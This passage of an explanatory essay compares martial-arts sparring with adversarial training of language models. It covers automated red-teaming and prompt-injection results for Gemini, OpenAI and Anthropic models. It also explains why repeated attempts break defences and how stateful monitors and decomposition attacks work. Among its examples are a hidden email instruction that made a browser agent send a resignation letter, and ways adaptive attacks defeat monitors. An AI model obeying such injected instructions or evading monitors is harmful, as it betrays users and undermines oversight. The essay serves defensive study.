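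A developer can also vary the attacker's assignments before training begins. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a large model list specific examples of each forbidden goal and ways to disguise them. They combined these into 36,220 different assignments for an attacker. After training, the attacker performed better even on goals that its assignments had not included. The models it attacked did not learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to defend itself better by training against such an attacker.

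### Two learners going round in circles

Liu and colleagues prove that co-training would produce a safe defender if it reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Their judge gives harmful answers a negative score and plain refusals a score of zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any request still got a harmful answer, the attacker could push the score below zero by switching to that request, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

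The proof assumes that the judge is always right, and it doesn't show that training will ever reach equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two learners can keep beating each other without getting better at the game. Ann starts by always playing rock. Bob learns to play paper, Ann changes to scissors, Bob to rock, Ann to paper, Bob to scissors, and Ann goes back to rock. Each change beats the opponent's current choice, but after all six, a stranger who always plays paper would beat Ann as easily as at the start.

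Training a language model can produce the same kind of cycle if the defender loses resistance to old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. For example, it might learn to refuse harmful requests framed as thrillers, then become more vulnerable to them again while training against ciphers and role-play. Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, a defender can in principle resist all three at once, so practising on old attacks may be enough to prevent the cycle.

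In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. Once Ann has played rock, paper and scissors equally often, no move gives Bob an advantage against her record. Over a long game, both players' records approach one-third of each move, a mixture that no opponent can exploit. A language model trained this way would practise against attackers from every earlier round.

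Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the opponents more carefully. PSRO keeps a population of past attackers and defenders and tests every attacker against every defender. It uses the results to calculate a mixture of each side's members that the other side's existing members can't exploit. It then trains a new attacker against the mixture of defenders and a new defender against the mixture of attackers, and adds both to the population. If eight of ten past attackers use thrillers, practising equally against all ten would spend 80 per cent of the time on thrillers, whereas PSRO can spend more time on the other two if they are harder to stop.

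Training a population of attackers and defenders takes more computing, since matching each of ten attackers with each of ten defenders requires a hundred match-ups. It also can't prepare a defender for a trick that no member of the population has found. AdvGRPO, AdvGame and Self-RedTeam each train one attacker against one defender, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest a pool of defenders as a next step.

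### Gemini's training on attacks against its predecessor

To prepare Gemini 2.5 for prompt injection, Google DeepMind used automated attackers that learn, but ran them against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the company generated thousands more attacks from the successful ones and produced a safe response to each. It then trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs, along with some reinforcement learning. The attacks were adaptive when the company found them, but were a largely fixed set by the time Gemini 2.5 trained on them.

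On 1,799 prompts with attacks recorded against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 per cent on the old model to 18 per cent on the new one. Then the researchers let the attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. In the scenarios below, the attacker tries to make the model send out the user's passport number by email or through a calendar event. The percentages show how often the attacker's best hidden instruction worked across different test conversations:

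| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The training helped, cutting the average attack success rate over the six cases from 89 to 42 per cent. It worked best against Beam Search, which adds random-looking text, and less well against methods that write ordinary sentences. Gemini 2.5's training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which might explain why TAP did so well in the calendar scenario. But Actor-Critic's success rate fell further there than in the email scenario, so the lack of calendar training can't be the whole explanation.

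In the calendar scenario, a written warning not to reveal private information was more effective than the training. The warning reduced TAP's success to 10.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0, and the warning and training together reduced it to 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The drawback of the warning is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example when it fills in a booking.

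### OpenAI's learned attackers

OpenAI has put learning attackers into its regular training. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that practises on the company's browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would react, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the private reasoning, so the company's attacker has an advantage.

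In one attack it found, an email contained hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks that still work, and has released one of these versions to all Atlas users. The company still thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

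OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger attacker, which trained against a group of different defender models while they learned to resist it. This group is closer to a population than anything in the academic studies, although OpenAI doesn't say how it chose or weighted the defenders. When the company repeated a public contest on a copy of its test environment, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and human attackers did so in 13 per cent.

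OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had stopped learning by then, but OpenAI had already been through several rounds, using less powerful versions to help train each model since GPT-5.3. An early version had found that text imitating a model's private reasoning fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time. The same kind of attack now works on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version, less than 10 per cent of the time.

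GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive through the chat. Attacks hidden in web pages, files and other outside material succeed more often, at an average rate of 3.77 per cent according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If every attempt had an independent 3.77 per cent chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others, but a persistent attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would still be considerably higher than 3.77 per cent.

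The 0.05 per cent figure also comes from an opponent that GPT-5.6 had trained against. A harder test would continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 and then measure GPT-Red's success again, as the Go researchers did with their attackers, but OpenAI gives no figure for this. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests on old jailbreaks and new rounds with the latest internal attackers. It calls the model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no success rates.

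### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also show that prompt injection now succeeds less often. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 per cent succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, resistance to indirect prompt injection has improved again.

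None out of 129 is impressive, but if 2 per cent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable ones about 7 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the type of attacker. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, but it may miss techniques that nobody has found yet.

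Fifteen attempts may also be too few. VentureBeat reports that in an Anthropic system card from February 2026, attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

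## Where the comparison between martial arts and AI breaks down

An attacker who gets 200 tries at an AI agent has an advantage that no judo opponent has. This is one of several reasons to doubt that sparring prepares a model for attack as well as it prepares a fighter for a bout. The case for training models by sparring has four premises:

1. Practice against prearranged attacks leaves out an opponent who adapts.
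2. Sparring supplies one.
3. Defenders who have practised against adapting opponents cope better with new ones.
4. People who attack AI models are like opponents in a bout.

If all four are true, developers should train their models against attackers that learn.

A prearranged attack doesn't adapt, but a defender may not need to practise against attacks that do. Anthropic used prepared examples to train its filters to block weapons questions, and the filters held out for thousands of hours against people who changed their approach after each failure.

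A sparring partner is an adapting opponent only if they keep finding new attacks. Australia's taekwondo fighters already knew their team-mates' tricks, and all nine attackers in the Go experiment used versions of the same trick.

Some evidence suggests that practice against a learning attacker carries over to other attacks. AdvGame's defender, for example, resisted unfamiliar automated attacks such as PAIR far better than the original model did, though only at those attacks' default settings.

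The last premise is the weakest, because someone attacking an AI model has several advantages that an opponent in a bout lacks.

### The model stays still

Two fighters change each other's behaviour as they fight. *Applying an ecological dynamics framework to mixed martial arts training* (Yearby, Myszka and colleagues, 2024) describes how both fighters constantly shift between attack and defence. Their coaches can also advise them in the one-minute rest between rounds. If a fighter notices that his opponent drops her left hand after a jab, he may be able to exploit it once or twice before she or her coach notices too.

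A released model usually stays the same while people study it, because its parameters don't change between updates and it normally doesn't remember their earlier conversations. If it refuses less firmly on Monday when a request looks like a chemistry exercise, it will probably do the same on Tuesday, when the attacker returns with a better version of the request.

Anyone who downloads a model with public parameters can practise attacks on a copy that doesn't tire or remember earlier attempts. If a judo player had such a copy of his next opponent, he could try ten thousand attacks on it, keep the best one, and use it in the first seconds of the real match. Her years of randori would help her less than usual, because she would be facing for the first time an attack he had already perfected on the copy.

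A model also can't counterattack. A judo player who turns in for a throw risks his own balance, and a good opponent may counter by throwing him. This limits how often he attacks and how much he experiments. Someone attacking a chatbot usually risks only a refusal, which wastes a few seconds and perhaps a small fee.

### A hundred tries at 2 per cent

When failure is cheap, even a small chance of success adds up. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

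1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attacker with a 2 per cent chance of success per try has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The chance passes one half at the 35th try. A judo opponent with the same odds who gets five real chances in a match would succeed at least once in about 10 per cent of matches.

Real tries aren't independent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula but warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. Unequal difficulty lowers the share of tasks broken. Suppose an attacker has a 4 per cent chance per try on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is still 2 per cent, but the attacker now breaks only about 49 per cent of the tasks with 100 tries at each. Adaptation can raise the share, since an attacker who learns from each failure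 has a better chance the next time.

In published tests of prompt injection, repeated tries have succeeded less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for up to 100 attempts. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports on an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The figures below are for models without additional safeguards in the coding test, and the predictions assume that every try has the same independent chance:

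| Model | Success per try | Tries | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | nearly 100% | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |

With Opus 4.8, all 200 attempts failed in 17 of the 40 scenarios. In the other 23, the attacker succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on average, so the overall rate of 7 per cent doesn't describe either group well. Opus 5 did much better, with more than 99 per cent of attempts failing, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios.

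*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains this pattern for repeated attempts in general.

In this 2025 paper, the chance that every try fails on any single problem shrinks exponentially as the number of tries grows. Averaged over many problems of unequal difficulty, the failure rate typically shrinks much more slowly, because tries at the hardest problems keep failing. An attacker who needs one particular person's files may therefore be stuck with a hard case, while one who will take anyone's files can move on to an easier case.

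A long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026) commented that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. Further attacks no better than those already tried might also succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of success, all 6,000 would still fail about 5 per cent of the time.

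### One attack, many victims

Attacks on a language model are easier to share and reuse than ways of beating a judo player. A judo player who discovers that an opponent always steps back with her right leg can tell his club-mates, but they still have to master the throw that exploits it, and they may never meet her. An attack on a language model is usually a piece of text that anyone can paste, and every copy of the model has the same weaknesses.

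In a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic points out that one hidden instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If the instruction fooled 1 agent in 500, and 10,000 agents read the page, about 20 would carry it out.

The same text may also work on other companies' models, though less reliably. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, recorded attacks worked on a different model 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also used a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners had chosen from a public competition because they worked on several models. A single attempt still succeeded only 3.1 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5. But copying takes so little effort that an attacker can try all 1,130.

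### Attackers who know the design

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Security engineers now widely apply Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. They do so because designs leak, attackers can often infer them from a system's behaviour, and a key is much easier to replace than a design.

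Judo meets this standard quite well. Its throws are in books, and every serious opponent has studied them. A player keeps only her next move secret, and she can change it at any moment, so her intention is rather like a cryptographic key.

A language model has no good equivalent. Its developer can hide the details of a filter, but an attacker can probe for weak spots without knowing those details. Nasr and colleagues usually beat MELON even when they knew nothing about the defence, so keeping its test secret was far from enough to protect it.

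A model's answers vary at random, but this can help the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. Another language model, acting as judge, counted no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but counted at least one harmful answer to half of the requests when they sent each 100 times. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since the researchers had not checked its accuracy and some answers were incoherent. They calculate that a judge that mistakes 1 per cent of failed attempts for successes could report success on about 40 per cent of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if every attempt had failed.

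### When one success is enough

A mixed martial arts bout usually has three rounds, so a fighter can lose the first and still win on the judges' scores. A judo player has less room for error, because one clean throw ends the match, but she can still win after losing most of the grip fighting and stumbling several times. If she loses, she can learn from it and enter another tournament.

An AI agent's first failure may do permanent damage. If it sends a user's inbox to a stranger, refusing later injections won't undo the leak. For this reason, Willison advises against using an AI system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, although he thinks recent training has made injections much harder.

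Many breaches do little harm on their own. One insulting poem from a chatbot is minor, and an amateur who wants to build a weapon needs good answers to many questions. But one breach is enough when the harm is immediate and irreversible, so a developer should decide which harms are of this kind before setting an acceptable success rate for attacks.

### Scouting, patching and closing accounts

Like attackers of AI, competitors can study a target that stays the same. They watch videos of their next opponent, look for habits and prepare a plan. But a video can't show how she would respond to an attack that nobody has tried on her, and she may change her style before the match. Yearby and colleagues cite Israel Adesanya, a former UFC middleweight champion, who tries to adjust his movements to each opponent. They also warn fighters against relying too heavily on a detailed plan for exploiting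 an opponent's weaknesses.

Developers also change their models. Rando and colleagues note that companies may constantly patch the models they host as new attacks appear, often without announcing it. Researchers then can't reproduce earlier results, but an attacker's discovery may also stop working. Attackers and developers therefore adapt to each other somewhat as fighters do in a bout, but more slowly. A fighter can respond within seconds, whereas Anthropic took about two weeks to retrain a filter after researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Developers also can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

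Companies can also make it harder for attackers to keep trying by limiting how many queries a customer may send and closing suspicious accounts. If a company closes each account after 10 suspicious tries, an attacker who needs 100 tries has to open ten accounts. This may deter him if each account requires a new phone number or credit card, but probably not if an email address is enough.

Anthropic describes its own adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. The test attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and make many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and each attempt raises the risk of getting caught.

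A company can also look back through its records. According to SecurityWeek, after a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. A review like this can't undo a breach, but the developer can use it to learn what to fix.

### Judging a series of queries together

Most filters are stateless, meaning they judge each request or conversation separately. An attacker can send a hundred slightly different versions of a request, and the filter will treat each one as the first. Stateful detection judges each new query using a record of earlier ones.

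Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed the method for image classifiers. An attacker who can't see a classifier's parameters usually has to send a long series of nearly identical pictures to find out which changes bring him closer to fooling it. The detector converts each picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists. It then measures the average distance from a new picture to the most similar ones the same user sent earlier. If the distance is too small, the company running the classifier cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures and measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would need.

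The detector can't catch an attack developed on another model, because the target receives only the finished picture. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and concluded that it remained secure. But *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adaptive attack published in 2023 broke defences of this type.

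Text is harder to compare than pictures because people can ask for the same thing in very different words. Many innocent users also ask similar questions. Sabolić and colleagues tested a defence that groups queries from all users by meaning. Once a group has five queries, a language model assesses whether a sample of them, taken together, looks like an attack. If it does, the defence blocks the group and every later query that falls into it.

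The stateful defence reduced the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that had beaten Anthropic's filters, from 77 to 0 per cent, and that of PAIR from 80 to 9 per cent. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the new defence, success rates rose to as high as 100 per cent. The defence also blocked 3.5 per cent of innocent queries, ten times as many as the stateless filter. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this type of defence always has to balance catching attacks against avoiding false alarms.

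A record of earlier messages also helps monitors detect a harmful task that someone has split into innocent-looking parts. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors given the conversation so far did better on such tasks than monitors given one message at a time, for all nine language models compared. With a Gemma model, for example, the monitor ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 96 per cent of the time with the record and 91 per cent without it.

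An attacker can also spread the parts over many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that links related activity across accounts. In a simulation with a hundred times as many innocent conversations as harmful ones, it caught 65.8 per cent of attacks, compared with 55 per cent for an ordinary monitor with the same rate of false alarms. Six people then attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user identities. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. But its advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows, and Brown and colleagues say it doesn't solve the problem.

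AI defence also has a limit that no amount of computing can remove. Suppose three new accounts each ask a harmless question, and the three answers together would complete a harmful task. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one attacker. If the requests look the same in both cases, the company must treat them the same way, either helping the attacker or refusing the strangers.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* and show that the defender's position gets worse when attackers can retry. They also tested ten defences on 91 tasks. The defences were allowed to refuse at most 1 per cent of innocent requests for the same information and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. The researchers suggest linking accounts to people more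 reliably, making new identities harder to obtain, or controlling how people use the answers. The first two would also burden innocent users who want privacy or can't easily prove who they are.

### What is left of the comparison

Despite all these differences, the distinction between known and unknown attacks matters in both fields. When a judo student stops a throw they have practised defending against, or a model resists a recorded jailbreak it was trained on, the result shows that they can handle a familiar attack, but not how they will handle a new one.

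Ordinary sparring doesn't represent an attacker on an AI model well, because a sparring partner has to defend himself, gets tired and has only a few chances before his opponent adapts. Patches and account limits put some similar limits on attacks against a hosted model, but they don't protect a model that anyone can download. A sparring test for a downloadable model would have to let the attacker keep learning while the model stays fixed, allow thousands of attempts, and count a single irreversible breach as a loss.
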